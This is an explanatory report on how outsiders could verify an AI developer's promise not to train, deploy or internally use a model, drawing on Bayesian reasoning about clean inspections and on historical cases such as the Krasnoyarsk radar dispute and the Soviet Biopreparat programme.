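# Verifying that AI developers are not training, deploying or internally using a model

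## Why a promise to refrain is hard to check

An AI developer can make three main negative commitments: not to train a model, not to deploy it (supply it to anyone outside the company), or not to use it internally for its own work. Verification means finding out whether the developer is keeping its promise. This is now a practical question. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the start of training for its next model until January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, also reported a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve future ones.

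An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Developers train models on AI chips, which are specialised processors housed by the thousand in data centres. Compute is the processing work those chips do, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. General release makes a model available to the public or any paying customer, while restricted deployment limits it to selected governments, companies or researchers. Internal use is also inference on the same kind of chips, but the developer itself is the user. Its engineers might have the model write code, run experiments or help build its successor, and nobody outside the company need ever see an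 output.

A rival developer would want to verify such a promise to know that it is not slowing down alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to stop training past a certain threshold, partly because the company saw little sense in one-sided commitments while competitors pressed on. By June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it was asking for a pause that all the leading developers would join and could verify. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the heads of several competing companies favoured slowing down that September, and that their proposals depended on one another's cooperation and to some extent on government.

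A regulator wants to know whether a company's account of itself is true, and it can often demand documents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed going further by giving embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company, nearly the same access as employees. He called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he suggested writing this access into law.

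Foreign states have the most difficulty checking, since they usually have no legal powers over the company and little trust in its government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

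### The asymmetry

If a developer claims to have released a model, anyone can confirm this by opening an account and using it. That one observation is enough, regardless of what else the developer did.

Suppose the developer claims not to have trained a model since June. This claim covers every week since then, every data centre the company owns or rents, every partner that might run the job on its behalf, and every technique that might count as training. Evidence of training at one data centre would refute the claim, but inspectors could find none at a thousand data centres and still not have established it. If a check finds no breach, the developer may have kept its promise, or someone may have hidden the breach well.

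Veterinary scientists have spent decades on a problem with the same structure, which is how to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that absolute proof would require testing every animal at the same time with a test that never errs, and neither is possible. Vets instead pick a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection they want to be able to detect, and estimate how likely their sampling would be to miss an infection at that level. This can show that the true level is probably below the one they chose, but it can't prove that the level is zero.

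Anyone checking an AI developer has to decide how large an activity must be to count. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Work of that size has a physical footprint, but smaller work quickly becomes harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Scher regards clusters that small as effectively undetectable, though testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes much more compute and is therefore easier to detect. A promise not to pretrain a giant model is thus much easier to check than a promise not to do research towards one.

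The three promises also differ in how visible a breach would be. A general release is public by definition. A restricted deployment is visible to the customers, who may have agreed not to disclose it. Internal use may leave no trace outside the company, and Baker and colleagues note that testing a company's public products would not reveal a model it runs privately.

### Declarations, coverage and sensitivity

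Checking nearly always begins with a declaration, a party's own statement of what it has and what it did or did not do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* holds that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight. The overseer has to check both the declaration's correctness (whether what the party declared is true) and its completeness (whether the party declared everything it should have).

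The distinction comes from nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and agree to accept inspection (International Atomic Energy Agency [IAEA], *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). In IAEA training slides, correctness means that nobody has diverted the material the state declared, and completeness means that there is no undeclared material. The IAEA set out in the 1990s to extend its system from correctness to completeness, according to an article in the agency's bulletin. This led to the Additional Protocol of May 1997, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

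Checking that a state has declared all its nuclear material has proved much harder than checking the material it has declared. Where a state has accepted only the basic inspection agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency does not report that the state has no undeclared facilities, because it has very limited means of following up a suspicion, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The same paper describes tips from national intelligence services as apparently irreplaceable for finding suspect sites. Even the Additional Protocol does not settle the question quickly. For 2024, 137 states had both a basic agreement and the protocol in force, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this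 only for the declared material and was still evaluating whether there was any more.

Baker and colleagues apply this division to AI. A checker has to establish that the developer described its declared uses of compute accurately and that those uses were within the rules. It also has to establish that declared data centres did no undeclared work and that no undeclared data centres exist. Research on some of these tasks is further along than on others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to show that a known cluster of chips ran only what its operator declared. The paper does not cover hidden clusters.

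Coverage is the share of possible breaches that a set of checks could detect, and sensitivity is the chance that the checks will detect a breach within that share. A perfect monitor on every known cluster would have 100% sensitivity, but its coverage would exclude any training done elsewhere.

Making a declaration can also penalize the developer. Anthropic's older safety policy tied burdensome measures, or even a pause, to the company's own finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports the company's later reasoning that this gave it an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed. If a duty to stop starts only when the developer says so, a checker needs an independent way to tell whether the conditions for stopping have been met.

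### What a run of clean checks is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns all this into numbers. Let *v* be the prior chance of a breach, meaning how likely the checker thought it before looking. Let *d* be the sensitivity of one check, and *n* the number of checks, all of which have come back clean. Assume for now that there are no false alarms and that coverage is complete. The chance that there is a breach after all is then

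$$\frac{v(1-d)^n}{v(1-d)^n + (1-v)}$$

Suppose that 100 developers have made the same promise and 20 of them are breaking it (*v* = 0.2). Each round of checks catches a given offender 30% of the time (*d* = 0.3). After five rounds, the 80 honest developers all have clean records. Each offender has a 0.7 chance of escaping detection in each round, and 0.7⁵ is about 0.17, so about 3.4 of the 20 offenders have clean records too. The probability that a developer with a clean record is an offender is therefore 3.4/83.4, or about 4%, so even a fairly weak check has reduced suspicion substantially from the initial 20%.

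Now suppose that half of possible breaches lie outside coverage, say because they take place in data centres that the checker doesn't know about. Only ten of the 20 offenders can then be caught, and after five rounds about 1.7 of those remain uncaught. Adding the ten who can't be caught gives 11.7 offenders among 91.7 clean records, or about 13%. Further rounds can reduce only the 1.7. Even if it fell to zero, ten of the 90 remaining clean records would belong to offenders, so the share can't fall below about 11%.

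If *c* is coverage, the general formula replaces (1 − *d*)^*n* with *c*(1 − *d*)^*n* + (1 − *c*), and the floor is *v*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *vc*). The table keeps *v* at 20% and *d* at 30%.

| Coverage | After 1 clean check | After 5 | After 10 | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 14.9% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 17.2% | 16.8% | 16.7% |

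After the first few rounds, widening a check's coverage reduces suspicion more than repeating the same check. Suppose a checker with 50% coverage has five clean results, which leave suspicion at 12.7%. Five more clean results at the same coverage would lower it to 11.4%, while widening the original five checks to 80% coverage would lower it to 7.7%.

These figures probably overstate how much clean results should lower suspicion, because they treat breaches as if they fell inside or outside coverage by chance. A developer or state that means to cheat will choose where to do it. Baker and colleagues make this point about whole inspection regimes, which are roughly as strong as their weakest part because a rational cheat goes where detection is least likely. If the cheat knows exactly what the checks cover, nearly all breaches will be outside it, and five clean results will leave suspicion close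 to the 20% where it began. The formula also treats the checks as independent, but five inspectors who read the same incomplete log have done something closer to one check than to five.

Then there is *v*, for which nobody has a good source. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) includes a far more detailed model of this type for an arms inspection, organised around the question of whether the host is cheating, and it acknowledges that some of the probabilities in it are somewhat arbitrary. The choice has consequences. A hostile state that starts from 50% instead of 20% would still be at 14% after the same five clean checks with full coverage, and at 37% with half coverage. Two parties can agree on every observation and still disagree about whether the promise holds. (Coverage and sensitivity are at least things they could investigate together.)

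Clean results also become less reassuring over time, because a breach can begin after a check. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of polio monitoring in Australia, shows that when an infection can arrive at any time, repeated negative findings raise confidence only up to a ceiling. If the chance *p* that a breach begins in each period is smaller than the check's sensitivity *d*, the estimated probability of a breach just before each check settles at *p*/*d* as clean results accumulate. With a sensitivity of 30% and a 5% chance of a new breach per period, it settles at about 17% before each check and 12% straight after, even with full coverage. In this case, a more sensitive check would lower both figures.

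Baron, Vepkhvadze and colleagues (2026) faced both limits in *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*. They used samples from 2019 and 2020 to estimate the chance that Georgia and Armenia were free of a viral disease of sheep and goats. They excluded areas nobody had sampled and state that their results apply only to the rest. For each new year, they also lowered their confidence from the previous year to allow for an assumed 1%, 5% or 10% chance that the virus had crossed a border in the meantime. Georgia had an outbreak in 2024. Genetic evidence suggested that the virus had been newly introduced rather than surviving from the country's 2016 outbreak, so the clean results may well have been right at the time.

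### False alarms, and the honest party's problem

Unlike the checks described so far, real checks sometimes raise an alarm when the party is honest, and the checker has to decide how many false alarms to accept. *SNIF* (2010), a proposal to find hidden nuclear reactors by the neutrinos they emit, describes the trade-off. A detector registers a fluctuating number of background events even when there is no hidden reactor, so the operators sound the alarm only if the count exceeds the expected background by a certain margin. They set that margin according to the rate of false alarms they will tolerate.

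A reactor detector might record 100 background events, give or take about 10 from random variation. An alarm set at 116 events would go off falsely about 5% of the time and would catch a reactor that adds 20 events about 63% of the time. Raising the threshold to 130 would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the alarm would then catch the same reactor only about 18% of the time. Monitoring an AI data centre involves a similar trade-off, because a jump in power use might come from a forbidden training run or from a busy week for customers.

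With a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, and *v* and *d* as before, a single alarm raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 60%, which still leaves a 40% chance that the party is innocent. Over twenty independent checks, an honest party has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Without a way to resolve these alarms, more checking will eventually cast suspicion on nearly everyone.

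Vets usually assume that their surveillance as a whole produces no false alarms because, as Meletis and colleagues explain, somebody investigates every positive result until it is confirmed or shown to be mistaken. Baron and colleagues did this with animals whose blood contained antibodies to the virus, and their calculation treated the animals as healthy because follow-up found no viral genetic material and no symptoms. The formula above also assumes no false alarms, so it depends on somebody having the access to go back and look again. For AI, Baker and colleagues list steps a checker could take when a finding is ambiguous, from requesting clarification and running a focused investigation to temporarily halting the data centre or imposing a partial penalty.

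An honest developer may be unable to clear itself, because it can't produce a model that doesn't exist as evidence. It can open every site it has, but it can't show that the list of sites is complete, so the 11% floor in the worked example applies to it as much as to a cheating developer. It also may not have kept the relevant records, since nobody had asked for them at the time. Iraq, which failed to prove that it had disarmed, is the best-known case of a state in a similar position. An honest developer also has legitimate secrets. Model weights and training methods are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security in which even the location or capacity of a data centre may reveal sensitive information. Honest and cheating developers can therefore refuse the same inspection for the same stated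 reason. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear practice allows inspectors to presume the worst of a party that won't cooperate. That presumption penalizes stonewalling, but it is also harsh on a party with real secrets to protect.

### Wording a promise so that others can check it

How hard a promise is to check depends largely on exactly what was promised, which the drafters can partly control. The simplest way to make checking easier is to promise less. Podvig (2021), in *Verifying The Absence Of Nuclear Weapons In A Field Exercise*, considers a promise to keep nuclear weapons away from particular bases, rather than to have none. Inspectors then have a finite place to search, and because they are confirming that no weapons are there, they don't need access to secrets about how the weapons work. Podvig (2023), in *Verifying the Absence of Nuclear Weapons*, reports on an experiment in which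 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research tested this idea at specified storage sites. Snyder (2018), in *Tools and Procedures for Verifying the Absence of Nuclear Weapons*, says inspectors should also confirm that the site could not support a permanent deployment, because the assurance from a visit that finds no weapons then lasts longer.

A narrow promise is easier to check, but it rules out less. If a country promises to keep weapons out of one base, the weapons may be at another. Similarly, a checker may be able to thoroughly verify a developer's promise not to run a named model in a named data centre, but the developer could still run that model elsewhere. A narrow promise can still be worth having if it covers the dangerous act, or if the alternative is a broad promise that no one can check. Baker and colleagues observe, for instance, that a claim about development alone lets the checker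 skip or simplify some of the work needed to check a claim about both development and deployment.

It also helps to tie the promise to something countable, such as a limit in FLOP, because people can dispute what counts as "dangerous" training. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bans training runs above one compute threshold, requires inspectors' approval for runs above a lower one, and does not restrict smaller runs. Compute suits this purpose because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board says, it is physical, measurable and concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But compute is only a proxy for harmful capabilities. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" may fail to capture the capabilities it is meant to prevent, and better algorithms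 let developers get more out of the same number of operations each year.

A promise with a fixed period gives the checker a limited time to account for. It also limits how stale the evidence can become, since a breach could begin at any time after a check. But a breach discovered after the period ends may be found too late to change anything. Meletis and colleagues say a claim of freedom from disease must specify in advance the dates it covers, what counts as a case, which population it covers, and the design prevalence, which is the level of disease the survey is designed to detect. Nearly the same list applies to AI. The promise must specify which models are forbidden and whether smaller versions count, whether it covers subsidiaries, contractors and cloud partners, and how large a breach must be before the checks should be expected to catch it. A party that leaves these points open can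 comply with its own reading of the promise while doing what everyone else thinks it forbids.

Finally, the promise can come with a duty to keep records. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research includes record-keeping with disclosure on request, and periodic statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no forbidden work is under way or planned. A developer can't show directly that a training run didn't happen, but it can produce a log that accounts for every hour of every chip it has declared. If the drafters make a missing log a breach in itself, the checker no longer has to prove what the chips were doing in the gap. Logs help a lot with correctness but less with completeness, because even a flawless log of the declared chips omits any chips the developer didn't declare.

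## The Krasnoyarsk radar: a visible breach with a disputed purpose

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is an early example of a promise tied to something visible. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to build a nationwide defence against long-range nuclear missiles, though each could keep a small local system. A nationwide defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads. Early warning of an attack also requires large radars, and the two kinds can look much alike. The negotiators wanted to allow early warning without letting either side lay the foundations of a nationwide defence.

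### Location as a stand-in for intent

In Article VI of the treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each side undertook not to deploy new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A summary of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website explains that a radar on the border facing outward adds little to the defence of the interior. An inland radar facing across the country's own territory might add a good deal.

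Location was also easier to check than intent, because satellites can photograph it. Large radars take years to build, so if one side started building them in the wrong places, the other would have years of warning before a nationwide defence was ready. A staff paper that Powell sent to President Reagan in July 1988 said that all the agencies involved considered the radar rule essential for this reason (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*).

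However, the rule exempted large phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically) if their purpose was to track objects in space or help verify arms agreements. These could stand anywhere and face any direction, according to the Reagan administration's first report on Soviet compliance (Reagan Library, 1984). The drafters had replaced a test of intent with a test of location, but the exception made intent matter again, so a party with an early-warning radar in the wrong place could say that it was for watching satellites.

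### Finding the radar

The treaty gave neither side the right to inspect the other's sites. Each relied on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other sensors.

In July 1983 US analysts identified a huge radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, the US government's photo-analysis office, described it in *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report that the CIA has since partly declassified. The receiver building was about 86 metres high.

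The discovery was public within weeks. *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), published on 5 August by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported that a satellite had photographed the site on a routine sweep. By April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* had printed a picture of the radar from a Swedish commercial supplier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The Soviet Union never denied that the radar existed.

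But analysts had found the radar late. The National Photographic Interpretation Center compared it with similar Soviet radars whose construction it had followed, and estimated that work had been under way for two to two and a half years, since about 1981. Cloud hid the receiver even on the first image that showed the transmitter. Detection took about two years even though satellites can find an 86-metre building much more easily than a weapons programme hidden inside civilian industry, such as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat. The delay mattered because the rule was supposed to provide warning time, and Powell noted that the construction already finished had used up some of it.

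### What it was for

The United States raised the radar that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US-Soviet forum that the treaty had set up for such questions. The commission could not issue rulings, so it worked only when both sides wanted a solution. It had settled an earlier dispute about purpose, when the United States suspected the Soviet Union of digging new missile silos. Soviet officials said the structures were command centres, and eventually laid out the pieces where US satellites could see them. This time they said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the Americans did not believe them.

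The photographs gave the Americans good grounds for doubt. The National Photographic Interpretation Center measured the tilt of the antenna faces, which affects how much of the sky a radar can cover. The tilt at Abalakovo was 20 degrees, the same as at three sister radars and at the older Soviet early-warning radars. That angle let the older radars follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defence were tilted at 25 degrees, and Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined antennas at four tilts, from 20 to 80 degrees, to cover the whole sky. The new radar also pointed at a gap in the Soviet early-warning network. By January 1984, six months after the discovery, the analysts had concluded that it was for early warning, which the treaty did not allow at that site.

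This evidence was strong but indirect, because it depended on the radar's resemblance to other radars. Later evidence supported the same conclusion. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a June 1986 CIA report which concluded that the radar was meant to close the early-warning gap, and that the Soviet Union had put it inland to save money and be near transport. The CIA did not declassify any of the report until 2000.

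Soviet officials privately agreed about the breach. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a senior arms-control official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, conceded in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced the interior. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, has published the note. Katayev also recorded that the Americans disputed his government's repeated explanation that the radar was for space tracking. The Soviet government took almost three more years to admit the breach publicly.

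In September 1987 it did something almost as unexpected, and let Americans in. Three members of Congress, four congressional staff and two outside scientists spent about four hours at the site. They took some 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). One of the three, Jim Moody, weighed the possible purposes in the Christian Science Monitor's *A visit to Krasnoyarsk*:

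- Directing a missile defence seemed very unlikely, since nobody had strengthened the buildings against nuclear blasts and the radar would work at the wrong frequency.
- Space tracking did not fit well either, because the frequency was wrong for that too and the radar did not face the best way.
- Early warning suited the location best, though Moody would have expected blast protection and an independent power supply.

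The visit changed few minds in Washington. In *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, Reagan (1987) told Congress that the visitors' observations "in no way change" the assessment that the radar was for detecting and tracking missiles. Time's *Space* reported that the inspection had added little because US satellite photographs were already so detailed.

The visit did add information about the inside of the buildings. A compliance report of March 1987, also held by the Reagan Library (1987), said that the radar had appeared complete from the outside in 1986, but the visitors judged that it was still at least two years from working. On 23 October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the US secretary of state that construction would stop for a year. Reagan's report pointed out that the remaining work was indoors, so it would be difficult to tell whether it had stopped.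 (A 1989 newspaper report dates the halt to October 1988, but Reagan's report and Hoffman both put Gorbachev's announcement a year earlier.) Anyone looking at a data centre's roof would have much the same difficulty telling AI training from inference.

### Whether it broke the treaty

Reagan's first compliance report, in January 1984, found that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty. In May 1987 the House of Representatives voted unanimously to call it a violation. By December of that year Reagan was calling it a clear violation and described the evidence of its purpose as conclusive.

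The visitors told reporters that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", and Moody argued that it might once it was fully deployed, which was about two years off. The treaty does say "deploy", so this reading was possible, but it would have defeated much of the rule's purpose. If construction didn't count, a party could legally build nearly all of the radars for a nationwide defence, and the other side could point to a violation only when it was too late for a warning.

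The Soviet Union also made counter-charges, first about new US radars in Texas and Georgia. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* noted that this was a weak case because both stood on the periphery of the United States, as the treaty required. The Soviet Union had a stronger complaint about Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, where the United States was replacing its early-warning radars with large phased-array models. In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials argued in a memo, the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, that the treaty forbade such radars outside a party's national territory. The United States replied that it was only modernising radars it already had. That reply was open to challenge because, according to Moody's account, the treaty allowed modernisation but not new early-warning radars, and the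 replacements were far more capable than the old ones.

In this second dispute, both sides knew that the radars existed and that they were for early warning. They disagreed only about whether a radar built on an old site counted as new, which photographs could not settle. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up its plans for Thule and Fylingdales, and it repeated the offer a year later. The United States refused both times, saying its own radars were legal.

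### Whether it mattered militarily

In a letter attached to Powell's paper, twenty senators argued that the breach mattered a great deal. They said that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar in the nationwide defence that the United States had planned in 1969. They also said that the Soviet Union had given up at least six minutes of warning time by building it inland, near missile bases. To the senators, this suggested that the radar was meant to run a missile defence. Gordon (1986) reports in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, called such radars the foundation of any territorial defence.

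The CIA was less alarmed. Robert Gates, then its deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that radars of this kind were vulnerable to direct attack and that nuclear explosions might blind them. He added that analysts disagreed about how well this one would suit a missile defence. Its reported frequency of about 150 megahertz was less than a tenth of that used by modern missile-defence radars, which made its tracking less accurate and worsened the blinding effect of nuclear explosions. The congressional visitors also found that the radar had ordinary windows on most floors and relied on outside power.

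*Radar enigma*, an opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor, made the best case for worrying anyway. It argued that a mediocre radar might be good enough if the Soviet Union struck first and faced only the few missiles the United States had left. This is possible, but it would be true of almost any radar, so it is little evidence of why the Soviet Union built this one. Cost explains the choice better, because the legal alternative was one or two much more expensive radars in the far northeast of Siberia, far from any major transport route.

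The radar's political effects were larger. Americans who argued that the Soviet Union cheated on treaties regularly cited it, and the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* reported that it had strengthened the case for Reagan's missile-defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

### How the dispute ended

By 1988 the US government had no serious doubt about the facts, but Reagan's advisers were split over whether to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend the treaty. Most thought the radar qualified, but according to Powell's paper, no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and some officials feared that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

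The United States held back new agreements instead. When a review of the treaty broke up that summer, US officials said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Soviet negotiators tried several ways to keep part of it. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record, shows the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promoting a plan to make it the basis of a new centre. Gorbachev had proposed an international centre for space research. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records US delegates repeating that the radar's location and orientation were themselves the violation. On that view, giving the radar a new use would not have ended the violation.

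In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed unconditionally to dismantle the radar. On 23 October, six years and three months after the Americans had found it, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quotes his explanation that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters". Hoffman finds a similar claim in the speech dubious, since Shevardnadze was one of the six who signed the 1987 memo. But that memo admits no breach, so his signature proves only that he knew about the dispute. US pressure probably mattered more than new evidence, because the case against the radar had changed little since 1984.

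Dismantling was also slow. In February 1990 the US government said that work had not yet begun, although a large crane had reportedly arrived. A year later, President Bush was still sending Congress a special report on the radar (Bush, 1991, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*).

Satellites showed at once that the radar existed, but the two sides spent most of the next six years arguing about its purpose. They could do so because the treaty made an exception for space-tracking radars. If it had banned every large phased-array radar in the interior, whatever its use, the July 1983 photographs would have been nearly enough to prove the breach. Such a ban would also have covered legitimate inland space-tracking radars, which both sides had wanted to keep. The disputes over Thule and Fylingdales suggest that even this broader ban would have left room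 for legal argument.

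## Biopreparat: a weapons programme hidden inside civilian industry

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. Whether an activity breaks the treaty depends largely on its purpose, so a state may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty's test is whether a state holds germs "of types and in quantities" that have no justification. When the members asked a United Nations group of experts to study verification in 1992, they wanted to know how to tell whether a state had failed that test.

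The treaty contains no inspection system. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's original draft provided for one and also banned research, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. When they ratified it in February 1975, they declared that they had no biological weapons, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

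The main history of the programme is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, lists the book's sources as interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British documents. The Russian military's files are still secret, so the generals' plans for using the weapons remain uncertain.

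### Hiding a programme inside an industry

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that it ran about forty facilities in fifteen cities, and that about a dozen of them did only weapons work. The Ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health ran other parts of the programme. Across the whole programme, at least seven or eight plants existed mainly for wartime production. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Inspectors looking for a stockpile could have missed these plants, because their military value lay in what they could make later.

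The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that grew microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that this gave Biopreparat a believable reason to exist. Civilian and weapons work also used much of the same equipment. A vaccine plant and an anthrax plant both grow bacteria in large tanks called fermenters, and both need sealed rooms to protect the workers. A chamber for spraying germs over animals can be used to test a weapon, or to test a mask or vaccine against one.

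The size of a plant's fermenters could be a clue to its military purpose. Those at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, held 20,000 litres, and Alibek writes that those at another site were larger than any Western drug company would use to make vaccines. But satellites can't photograph fermenters through a roof, and the buildings had nothing as distinctive as the 86-metre radar receiver near Krasnoyarsk.

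The civilian purpose was also partly real. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had done most to win political support for the new programme. Several thought that he cared little about weapons and wanted money for modern biology, which was easiest to get from the military. The Federation of American Scientists describes Biopreparat's staff as split about evenly between new weapons and work on cures and antidotes, while the University of Maryland slides put civilian work at 15%. Part of the gap may come from how each counts research on defences. Either way, Biopreparat had some civilian research it could show to visitors.

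Few insiders could have exposed the programme with any authority. The slides describe a system of cover stories, or "legends". The outer story was that an institute did civilian work. Staff with more access were told that it did secret research on defence against biological weapons, which the treaty allows. Only those with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many others must have guessed, and one senior scientist, Igor Domaradskij, said that only an infant could have failed to understand the work's purpose. But their guesses would have been much weaker evidence than the documents, which the KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled.

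### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The city contained Compound 19, a microbiology site that belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not Biopreparat.

Western newspapers reported the story in early 1980. US intelligence analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. These signs suggested a serious accident but were not conclusive. Soviet authorities had also set up road checkpoints to confiscate uninspected meat, as they would have done if the official story had been true.

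In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented that story in the United States, describing 96 anthrax cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, which they traced to diseased livestock. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, and three of his later co-authors attended the meetings and found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. They did not get into Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

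By then the KGB had taken the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) rebuilt the list of victims from other sources, including a government list used to compensate families, names on gravestones, notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives about where each person had been that week. The paper then mapped 66 patients. Sixty of them had lived, worked or attended army classes in a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away.

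The team also dated the release to Monday 2 April. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19 that began that day, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the line of cases only on the Monday. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site. Autopsies supported this conclusion by showing that the victims had breathed in the bacteria.

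The study disproved the tainted-meat story, but it did not by itself prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Officials at the site said they had been developing an improved vaccine, and a vaccine laboratory can also have a leak. Alibek later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, but Western inspectors have never entered the site to check. The cover-up is suspicious, though a government might also hide a legal but deadly accident. The study also appeared 15 years after the outbreak, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

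### The defector

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989 (Leitenberg dates this to October, but Zilinskas to March). British and American intelligence had already collected a good deal of worrying information by the mid-1980s. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), by the British weapons inspector David Kelly, says national leaders did not find this information credible enough to act on until Pasechnik defected.

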